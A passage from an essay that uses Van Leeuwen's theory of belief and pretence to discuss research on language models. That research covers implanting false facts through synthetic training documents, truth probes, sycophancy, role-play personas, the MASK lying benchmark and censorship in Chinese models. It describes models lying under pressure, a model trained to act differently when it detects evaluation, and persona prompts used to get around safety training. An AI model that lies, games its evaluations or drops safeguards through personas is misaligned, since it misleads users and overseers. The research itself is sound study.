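Slocum and colleagues tested how widely the models applied the false claims, using practical tasks like the smart oven, questions about consequences, and rough estimates that depend on the claim only indirectly. For example, how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment depends partly on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run. Except for the most absurd claims, the trained models usually answered as if the claim were true. They gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as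 in English, although all the training documents were in English.

The estimates are fairly close to what Van Leeuwen means by cognitive governance, since the question never mentions the claim. But models that had only read the claim in a system prompt also did well on these tests, as his theory would lead one to expect of pretence. Children who watched a teddy "pour" milk also worked out which part of the floor was "wet". To tell belief from pretence, researchers have to see what happens when there is a reason to stop pretending.

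Slocum and colleagues gave models a reason to answer correctly by putting them in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. Models that had only been told to pretend a false claim was true often dropped it. Models trained on the claim kept to it much more often, at least when it was reasonably plausible. This test is a rough counterpart to paying partisans for correct answers. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can't pay a model or be sure it would care about money, so a threat of harm to someone else is a useful substitute.

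Trained models also sometimes mentioned their false claims where they weren't relevant. One claim was that a committee advising the US drug regulator had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the answer mentioned Relyvrio. When another user wanted help with scenes of committees voting in a novel, the model supplied a doctor reviewing Relyvrio's results. The second example probably shows that the model had seen too much about Relyvrio, rather than governance of a fiction, because a novel about a committee doesn't need this drug in the way that a story about a marble statue falling overboard needs the fact that marble sinks. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the problem, as did starting each training document with a marker that the model did not have to learn to predict.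 The story of the underdone cake would be a cleaner test of governance, because the false claim would determine what happens next without anyone having to mention it.

### Warnings that made little difference

In some experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were false. Removing every expert and institution from the documents, or replacing them with famous ones, made no clear difference.

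People do not normally learn from testimony like this. Someone who reads a newspaper headed "everything here is made up" may misremember a story later, but usually won't come to believe most of it. In this kind of training, the model seems to absorb content without much assessment of its source, which fits the comparison with natural selection. Special authority also has little effect, since it hardly matters who makes the claim in a training document.

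Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend that false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This resembles the one-way relation that Van Leeuwen sees between factual belief and imagining. However, when the same instruction came with documents instead of chats, it only partly kept the model from adopting the false claims.

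### What a reading of "true" can mean

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activations for 200 true and false statements that placed real companies, artists, plants and other things in categories. They then applied the probes to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

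However, the probes gave much the same result for models given the claim only in a system prompt, and those models often abandoned it when challenged. A reading of "true" therefore doesn't show that a model would maintain the claim if the prompt changed. The probe may be detecting something like "true for the purposes of this conversation", which pretence would also produce.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and added 20 topics it had not been trained on. They then trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. Without the implanted truths, a probe could succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

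| Kind of false claim | Example | Survives challenges | Stricter probe detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |
| Technical but plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Recent event | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly | In two cases out of five |
| Event after the model's original training | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Mostly, but untrained models also tend to accept such claims | No |

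Most of the claims that took hold conflicted with little the model had already learned. The probability the model assigned to a false answer before it was trained on the false claims explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

Detecting a difference doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. When Slocum and colleagues broke one of the stricter probes into components, one that responds to impossible "what if" scenarios counted towards "false". This is relevant to Van Leeuwen's account, which treats hypothesising as a secondary attitude. But other components responded to how normal or conventional something is, and the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have been partly detecting a style of writing.

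Herrmann and Levinstein offer four standards for deciding whether something inside a model is a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** its readings are mostly right on settled questions that the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and survives rewording, so that if "Paris is in France" reads as true, its denial reads as false.
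- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing text. In their example, researchers alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, it was using the representation.

Accuracy alone is not enough to validate a probe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations.

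These standards help to establish whether a model represents truth at all, whereas Van Leeuwen's marks concern how it handles a particular claim. Use and coherence overlap with guiding behaviour and governance, but a well-worked-out theology could also be coherent and guide what a preacher says. Uniformity applies across subjects, not settings, so it doesn't show whether a claim stays active outside one kind of conversation. None of the standards requires a representation to respond to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, though they suggest some should perhaps stay stable within a conversation.

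### A claim that holds only behind a tag

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false claims, put each one in the tag, and trained the model to predict documents in which that claim was true. Then they tested the model on claims that were not in its training data. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

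On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, or about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in claims. On questions about consequences and in rough estimates, the new model came close to models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on a single claim each, except on claims about events after its original training. When a user pushed back, it backed down more often than those models did.

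They also used a technique that translates a model's activations into words, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. In the original model, these words came up strongly when the claim in the tag was false, but in the new model they came up no more strongly than when the claim was true.

This result doesn't fit either of Van Leeuwen's categories well. The model drew on the claim only inside the tag, whereas factual beliefs don't depend on setting in that way. But a secondary attitude is supposed to accompany a factual belief that stays active, as when the children at the picnic kept track of the Playdough, and the measurement found no sign of such a belief here. The result is closer to the beliefs with a built-in setting that Van Leeuwen found far-fetched in the case of the Vezo. Training may be able to produce such beliefs in a model even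 if they are far-fetched for people.

The absence of words like "false" is weak evidence, though, because a model could keep track of the truth without bringing up those words. In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using a claim without naming its source. They warn that this makes good behaviour on their main measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model to behave that way.

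They also tested whether the models could still tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The models trained on a single false claim largely lost this ability, while the model that kept false claims behind a tag retained most of it. The loss resembles the confusion Van Leeuwen expected if imaginings freely informed factual beliefs.

### When resistance counts as belief

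Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign that a model believes a claim. On Van Leeuwen's theory, resistance to evidence is a reason to doubt that an attitude is factual belief. If we take both criteria at face value, a model that never gave up its false claim would fully meet Slocum and colleagues' criterion for belief, but on Van Leeuwen's theory its attitude would resemble a creationist's.

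The two approaches conflict partly because they have different aims. Slocum and colleagues want to distinguish claims a model has taken in from claims it merely repeats, and a claim it drops at the first objection is probably one it merely repeats. Van Leeuwen wants to distinguish two attitudes, both of which people can hold sincerely. How to interpret a model's response to a challenge therefore depends largely on whether the challenge contains any evidence.

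Some of the challenges gave the model very little information. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This is a reason for general suspicion, but common sense can't establish a specific fact such as how Kansas voted. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues found that another model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

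In another challenge, a second language model generated arguments against the claim for several turns. In the published conversation about Kansas, its objection was that a 52–48 result was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. None of its messages mentioned that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. A person who sincerely but wrongly believed that the amendment had passed could also reasonably have kept believing it after hearing that argument.

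When researchers pointed out that a claim contradicted other facts, the trained models tended to keep it. They often said the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and treated the two as compatible. This is more worrying on Van Leeuwen's account, because factual beliefs should tend to disappear once a person recognises a contradiction. But people also try to explain away a contradiction before giving up a belief, so one exchange doesn't settle the question.

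The strongest challenge gave the models a detailed account of the truth that appeared to come from a web search. This substantially reduced their acceptance of the false claims. But when a search gave untrained models a detailed account of the false version, they often accepted it even though they had known the truth, so the first result doesn't clearly show that implanted claims respond to evidence. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models are very sensitive to authoritative material in a prompt, whichever side it supports.

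That result suggests that the implanted claims and the models' ordinary knowledge are similar, since the models abandon both in response to the same kind of material. It doesn't show that they abandon either for good reasons.

The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity showed the clearest sign of dependence on setting. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. The model might have something like two maps. It could also have only half-learned the law, so that the wording of the question determines whether it uses that law or well-established physics. Levy would say something similar about a physics teacher with a strong but mistaken intuition about how a ball moves.

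### Separating evidence from pressure

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the problem into two requirements. Let π(answer | P, C, Q) be the probability that a model gives an answer when it sees pressure P, background information C and question Q. The model is independent of pressure if adding an assertion of authority leaves these probabilities unchanged:

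π(answer | P, C, Q) = π(answer | no pressure, C, Q)

It is responsive to evidence if replacing C with different information, C′, does change them:

π(answer | P, C, Q) ≠ π(answer | P, C′, Q)

A model needs to meet both requirements, because it can meet the first by ignoring everything. Together they nearly draw the distinction that the third mark needs, but two adjustments are necessary. A model can meet the second requirement by changing its answer in the wrong direction, so researchers should also check that good evidence moves the answer the right way. They should also treat some appeals to authority as evidence rather than mere pressure, such as a professional baker's statement about oven temperatures. Van Leeuwen himself distinguishes people who know a subject from revered figures.

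*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) provides a useful design. It takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and introduces a wrong answer. Either a lookup tool returns that answer, or a sentence endorses it on behalf of the user, a neutral third party, an expert or an authoritative reference. The wrong answer stays the same, so any difference in the model's responses must come from how it is presented.

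*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) made a similar comparison using models that handle images as well as text, and its results suggest that rank isn't the main influence. On average, models gave in 57.9% of the time when simply told the wrong answer, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. If models treated authority as religious people are thought to treat a priest or guru, the appeal to authority should have worked at least as well as the bare statement. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, however, users who presented a full alternative account had more effect when they sounded more confident and authoritative, so authority may matter more when it comes with evidence.

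For an implanted claim, researchers could vary evidence and pressure separately. After asking about cakes, they would give the model one of these messages:

- The user insists several times that the answer is wrong.
- The user says the same, and adds that they are the chief executive of a software company.
- An anonymous user describes tests in which cakes baked at 450°F burned outside and stayed raw inside, while cakes at 350°F came out well.
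- An anonymous user provides a report of the same length and style, but about the temperature of icing.

The report on icing is included because models may respond to anything that looks like a report. In a made-up example, a model gives the false answer 90% of the time at first, 85% after insistence, 80% after the report on icing and 30% after the baking tests. The content of the tests accounts for 50 points of the fall, and insistence for only 5. If the last three figures were instead 35%, 40% and 30%, the model would mostly be changing its answer in response to whatever it had just read. Researchers should run the same test on a true fact the model learned in its original training, using invented evidence against it, to see how easily the model abandons ordinary knowledge.

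| What makes the model drop the claim | Closest human parallel |
|---|---|
| Good evidence, but not insistence or rank | Factual belief |
| The word of one particular source, but not evidence | Religious credence |
| Anything a user says with confidence | Agreeing with whoever is speaking |
| None of these | Intuitive belief |

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested how six models weigh testimony about spiritual and natural matters, and found a pattern that resembles Van Leeuwen's two kinds of authority. Five of the models gave a forecaster with a good record more credit on hidden natural causes, but almost none on spiritual ones. Being told that something is "a mystery" lowered the models' confidence in scientific claims but did not change their confidence in religious ones, whereas people lose some confidence in both.

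But the comparison has the same problem as comparing a belief that Margaret Thatcher is alive with a belief that Jesus is alive, because the contents differ. A model could treat every claim the same way and still have learned from human writing that being good at forecasting the weather doesn't make someone a reliable source about spirits.

Training a language model makes it possible to separate a claim's content from the style in which it is learned, which Van Leeuwen could not do. Researchers could invent a river spirit and train two copies of a model on documents that say it exists. One copy would learn the claim from plain documents, such as fishing guides and local news, and the other from hymns, sermons and creeds with the same factual details. Researchers could then compare how each copy plans a fishing trip, continues a story set on the river, and responds to evidence that the spirit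 doesn't exist. If the copies behaved alike, the reverent style would have made no difference to how the model held the claim. If only the second copy left the spirit out of its fishing plans and kept affirming its existence despite the evidence, the content could not explain the difference, because it was the same for both copies.

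## A language model playing a character

A system prompt can make a language model assert a falsehood without further training. If the prompt tells it to be a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, it will say that the Sun goes around the Earth. The children at the pretend picnic knew throughout that their cookies were Playdough, and one can ask whether the model likewise still represents the Earth as moving while it speaks as the astronomer. People also disagree about who is pretending when a model plays a character, which was obvious with the children.

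### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed treating everything a chatbot writes as role-play. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character probably would. On this view, the model is playing a part even when it writes that the capital of France is Paris, since a knowledgeable assistant would give that answer.

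A language model doesn't have to settle on one character in advance, as an actor usually does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it in twenty questions. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object, so if the user gives up and has it generate the final answer twice, it may name two different objects. Shanahan and colleagues think a model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and that this range narrows as the conversation continues.

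On this account, the model has no beliefs or voice of its own because it is "role-play all the way down". Taken literally, this means nobody is in the position of the child at the picnic, but the account still requires stored information. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will say, while playing a helpful assistant, that France are the champions, because that is what its parameters encode. This stored information could serve some of the functions of factual belief, even if nobody believes it.

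Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a way to distinguish three sources of false statements. If the model is making something up, its answer will vary when a user regenerates it several times. If its parameters encode wrong information, the answer will stay the same. If it is playing a deceptive character, the answer may also stay the same, but it should change in other conversations. For example, a dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age or its mileage, depending on which one the buyer doesn't know. The astronomer's answers would also change outside the role, but that doesn't show whether the true answer is still active within it.

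### Whose attitude it is

The role-play account was mainly about models before fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, extend it to finished chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many personas, or characters it can write as, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers attribute beliefs to a character in a novel.

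If a user asks a language model to play a medieval physician, an attitude to the four humours could belong to the model, the Assistant or the physician. The physician believes in the humours and the Assistant doesn't. Van Leeuwen's account of pretence requires a single mind that imagines one thing while factually believing another. The Assistant could be that mind, but only if it is still present in some form while the physician speaks.

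Marks and colleagues compare several views of what underlies the Assistant to ask where a chatbot's goals come from. Each view also suggests what could keep track of reality.

| View | What produces the physician's words | Who could keep track of reality |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | An alien agent that plays every character for its own ends | The alien agent |
| Actor | One persona playing another | The persona that is acting |
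| Author | An implied author telling a story | The author |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects a persona | Perhaps nobody, until the mechanism selects a persona who knows the facts |
| Operating system | A neutral simulation without goals | Only the characters, although the simulation draws on stored facts |

They are unsure which view is right, and behaviour alone may not settle it. In one of their examples, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows but lies. Or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who can give the same answer without lying. Likewise, the physician might be the Assistant playing a role or a separate persona who has never heard of the circulation of the blood.

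One experiment suggests that the Assistant has some influence on text the model writes in another voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the same model before its later training typically gave about even odds. This shows that a preference can carry over from one voice to another, though it doesn't follow that knowledge does too.

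Researchers can also measure how far a model has moved from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' activations as they answered the same questions in the voices of 275 characters. The activations varied most along a line with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants. When the researchers kept activations from moving too far from that end, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training.

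In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. A single message may therefore be enough to bring a model out of a role. But the axis measures which character is speaking, so a model could be far from the Assistant and still represent the Earth as moving.

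### Readings of "true" that reverse

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to distinguish right from wrong answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, so it classified wrong answers as right.

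That probe may have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. To control for this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on the same questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to rely on a signal that matched the facts in both cases. They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

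The new probe's readings stayed roughly stable for general science but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Correct answers to questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
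| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra results are the clearer of the two, because people dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are correct.

The model's stable answers about general facts don't show that it kept track of reality the way the children did. A child who remembered that dogs have noses but mistook the Playdough for a real cookie would have lost track of the one fact that mattered in the game.

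The reversal may mean that the model has no record of fact that stays the same across settings, or that it has one but the probe instead measures what counts as true within the conversation. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so the information about chakras is still there, and the correct answers return once the conversation is cleared. It is unclear whether any of that information is active while the model plays the character.

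Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change in belief as an explanation. When they had the model take both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth with each speaker. That would happen if the probe tracks what is true for the current speaker, but also if the model has no lasting record.

Their experiment with fiction is closer to the picnic, because a story is openly pretend and the children also knew they were playing, whereas little in the chakra conversation marks it as a game. However, the children took part in their game rather than narrating it as a writer narrates a story. The readings hardly changed after the model had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They shifted somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name, but still much less than in the conversations.

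### The same role, with true and false answers

A test that openly assigns the model a role in the prompt, then places true and false answers after that same prompt, would decide between the two interpretations. The probe must also be trained on data that separates truth from the character's beliefs. If the probe can still distinguish true from false answers, the model has a record of fact that the role doesn't overwrite. If good probes keep failing, that would favour the view that no such record exists.

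Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran much of this test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each answering both as the default assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a Party member from *1984* and a medieval physician. They call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says by default, even if the character believes it. In their main control, they put the assistant's true answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which prompt was used.

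Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed, particularly with this control. To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which a false answer has some feature that normally goes with truth:

- The false answer is more probable, because the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers and examples that follow it.
- The false answer agrees with a character's private belief, such as Nora's belief that 7 × 6 = 13, though nobody has told the model to express it.
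- The false answer follows an instruction that the true answer breaks, such as a request to use square brackets.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including cases where the answer conflicts with an instruction. It separated true from false answers best and passed all three tests. That is good evidence that a model playing an assigned character still represents the facts the character denies, and that some earlier failures came from the probes. It doesn't settle the chakra case, where the role built up over a long conversation. The obvious next step would be to run the new probe on that conversation.

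Even a successful probe has a limit, because information can be present without doing anything, so researchers also need to test behaviour.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined probes with tests of behaviour. They used 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and false claims they would have accepted, for example that light travels through an ether. Prompting alone changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Still, claims the character would have believed looked less false in the probe's readings than equally false claims the character would have rejected.

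The results for Llama 3.3 70B show how much the training method matters. On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

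The last row uses different claims, and its probe figure is for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a role can range from something like pretence to something like an implanted fact. The challenge was only "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," so the column on challenges measures responses to pressure more than responses to evidence.

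Sturgeon and colleagues put the test statements in the user's voice. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear whether the model would have made the statements itself. This is less of a worry because putting them in the model's own voice made no significant difference to the results.

### Neutral questions and statements under pressure

Another way to look for a record of fact is to compare what a model says in a role with what it says when nothing is at stake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,500 examples, each containing a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral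 answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie.

Grok 2 contradicted its neutral answer in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computation gave more accurate neutral answers but tended to contradict them more often. So ignorance can't explain the false statements, much as it couldn't for the partisans who gave the unflattering answer when offered money for it.

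But the neutral questions come in a separate conversation, so they show what the Assistant says by default, not what was active when the model made its false statement. A follow-up question in the same conversation comes closer to showing the second. Ren and colleagues showed GPT-4o its false or honest statement in the same conversation and asked whether it had been truthful, using wording meant to take it out of its persona. Its replies matched the researchers' verdict 83.6% of the time. But GPT-4o could have worked out the answer afterwards by comparing the statement with what it would now say.

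Other studies qualify these results. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between the benchmark's labels and the judgments of a language model that read the whole conversation, partly because models often lie about something other than the chosen claim. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in a direction associated with honesty raised its share of honest answers from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, which is evidence that the gap depends on more than what a model knows.

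It is less clear whether a model that contradicts itself in one setting will do so in others. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between the benchmark's lie rates and another measure of dishonesty across nine models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared twelve models' honesty scores with how often they won a game by deceiving other players, and again found no significant correlation. Samples this small could easily miss a moderate correlation. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but was about average at deceiving players, as one would expect of a model that treats lying in a game differently from lying in a press statement.

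Ren and colleagues left clear role-play and obvious fiction out of their benchmark because a false statement in those settings may not deceive anyone. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about lying under pressure than about pretending.

### A medieval physician and a real pain in the chest

Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval physician and takes the part of a miller seeking treatment. The physician blames an excess of black bile and recommends bleeding. Then the user writes that they, not the miller, have crushing chest pain spreading down one arm.

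If the user reports real chest pain during the role-play, a model that is tracking reality will tell them to call an ambulance. This parallels the children's surprise at a real bite, because something outside the game has made the real facts matter. But a model might give the same advice whenever the words "chest pain" appear, even when the miller has the pain, so the two cases need to be compared. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model recommends an ambulance in 95% of conversations where the user's pain is real. If it does so in only 5% of conversations where the pain is the miller's, it is distinguishing the two. If it does so in 90% of them, it is probably reacting to the words.

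Developers also train chatbots to respond carefully to medical emergencies, so the test should include a less dramatic case. The user could mention a biology exam tomorrow and ask what the heart does. A model that keeps track of reality should answer that the heart pumps blood, even if the physician it is playing believes otherwise.

Governance has to run only from fact to fiction. Real facts should fill in the story, so that a miller who is bled too much grows faint even if no one has mentioned blood loss. The conventions of a tale may allow a charm to work, which Van Leeuwen would call a genre truth. But the physician character's theory shouldn't affect advice to the real user. If the model recommends an ambulance and then warns against cold foods because they increase phlegm, the fiction has changed what it treats as fact.

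The model leaves the role when it stops speaking as the physician, which is different from tracking reality. It could track reality while still in the role, by saying in the physician's voice that the user must call an ambulance at once. It could also leave the role because the conversation had become long or confusing, without having registered any danger.

Leaving the role also doesn't show that the model was already keeping track of the facts before the user mentioned the pain. On the router view, the message may have switched the model from a persona who knows nothing of heart attacks to one who does. To find out, the user could ask the physician for a potion that real guests will drink at a party. If the model stays in character and prescribes honey and wine but no mercury, its knowledge of poisons is guiding the physician's words, much as a child's knowledge of Playdough helps her use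 it as a "cookie". Researchers could also apply a well-tested truth probe to the physician's last few sentences before the user mentions the pain.

Some messages will be ambiguous, such as "my chest hurts" with no sign of whether the user or the character is speaking. A model that stays in role may have overlooked the possibility that the pain is real, or may have judged it unlikely. Either way, it should ask. Even if only one such message in twenty were real, asking would be worth interrupting the other nineteen games.

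### When the model can tell that it is a test

All of these tests are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that researchers are testing it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain annotations to its code only during evaluations. The model then started adding them when it was told, or could work out, that someone was evaluating it. So a model could call an ambulance for the user because the scene looks like a safety test, but stay in character when a real user is less explicit.

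This is a version of Van Leeuwen's refrigerator-light problem, but the bias probably runs the other way. Asking a believer about God may activate the credence, whereas asking a model a plain factual question is more likely to bring back the Assistant and make the model look better at tracking reality than it was a moment earlier. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking questions in their own experiments may change the role the model is playing.

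They also tried a direct version, adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticises those answers. The probe's readings moved partway back towards the facts, but not far enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. Because the exchange combined news of an evaluation with detailed self-criticism, the result doesn't show which of the two had the effect. A better experiment would announce the evaluation in one copy of the conversation, ask for the review without mentioning an evaluation in another, and change the subject in a third.

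Researchers can watch believers when nobody has raised the subject of faith, but a model produces nothing without a prompt. They can still make the prompt look less like a test, which is why Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "ABC Company." The party potion may work better than the chest pain because it also looks less like a test, giving the model a practical use for a fact without asking whether the model knows it. Researchers should also run each scene in a realistic version and an obviously artificial one. If the physician leaves out the mercury only in the artificial version, the model's caution depends on the scene looking like a test.

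## A language model trained to repeat an official line

A user can usually end a role-play by changing the subject, but developers can train a model to handle certain subjects the same way in every conversation. Several models from Chinese companies refuse to discuss the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, or give the government's account of it. Such a model is the closest counterpart to Van Leeuwen's Maoist, who denies that Mao's policies caused a famine but may still know the records.

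Chinese companies have a legal reason to train models this way. Rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". As CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) explains, a company seeking approval must submit a test of 2,000 questions. Its model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and must refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

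### Refusing and asserting

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the American ones less than 3%. The Chinese models gave completely inaccurate answers about 8% to 22% of the time and the American ones about 6% to 10%, a smaller difference than in refusals. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it.

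Much of the difference therefore comes from the models' refusals. A refusal is weak evidence of an attitude to the official account, because a person who won't discuss a famine hasn't denied that it happened. Some refusals may also come from filters that a company runs in front of its model. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line, so filters can't be the whole explanation.

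Some of the false answers don't look like credences either. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A loyal Maoist might call Liu a criminal, as the Chinese government did, but wouldn't call him Japanese.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured assertions more directly by checking models' answers for official Chinese claims. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading claims as American models did. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS. CAISI's announcement quoted the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This political framing doesn't make the count wrong, but a test about Chinese claims can't measure how often American models repeat the US government's claims.

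### Models from other countries

Models from outside China also avoid political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused questions about political figures at very high rates when asked in Russian. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these refusals happened only because the model couldn't identify the person.

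American models also treat governments unequally. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes its tests of ten models, most of them American. According to the Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of countries that punish such criticism, and 14% for countries that don't. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about any country. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* quotes the Board's statement that it "cannot determine the causes" of the pattern.

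In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared requests that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. All of them asked in English for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity.

| Setting of the request | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
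| Invented places | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Both groups are more cautious about China, though the Chinese models are far more so. Because the prompts were requests for help rather than questions of fact, the results are evidence about what models will do but not about what they represent as true.

### The same question in two languages

Factual belief guides a person in every setting where it is relevant. A bilingual historian who factually believes that soldiers killed protesters will say so in either language, provided she is free to speak. Many models answer differently depending on the language:

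| Model | What the figure counts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers that agree with misleading official claims | 12% | 5% |
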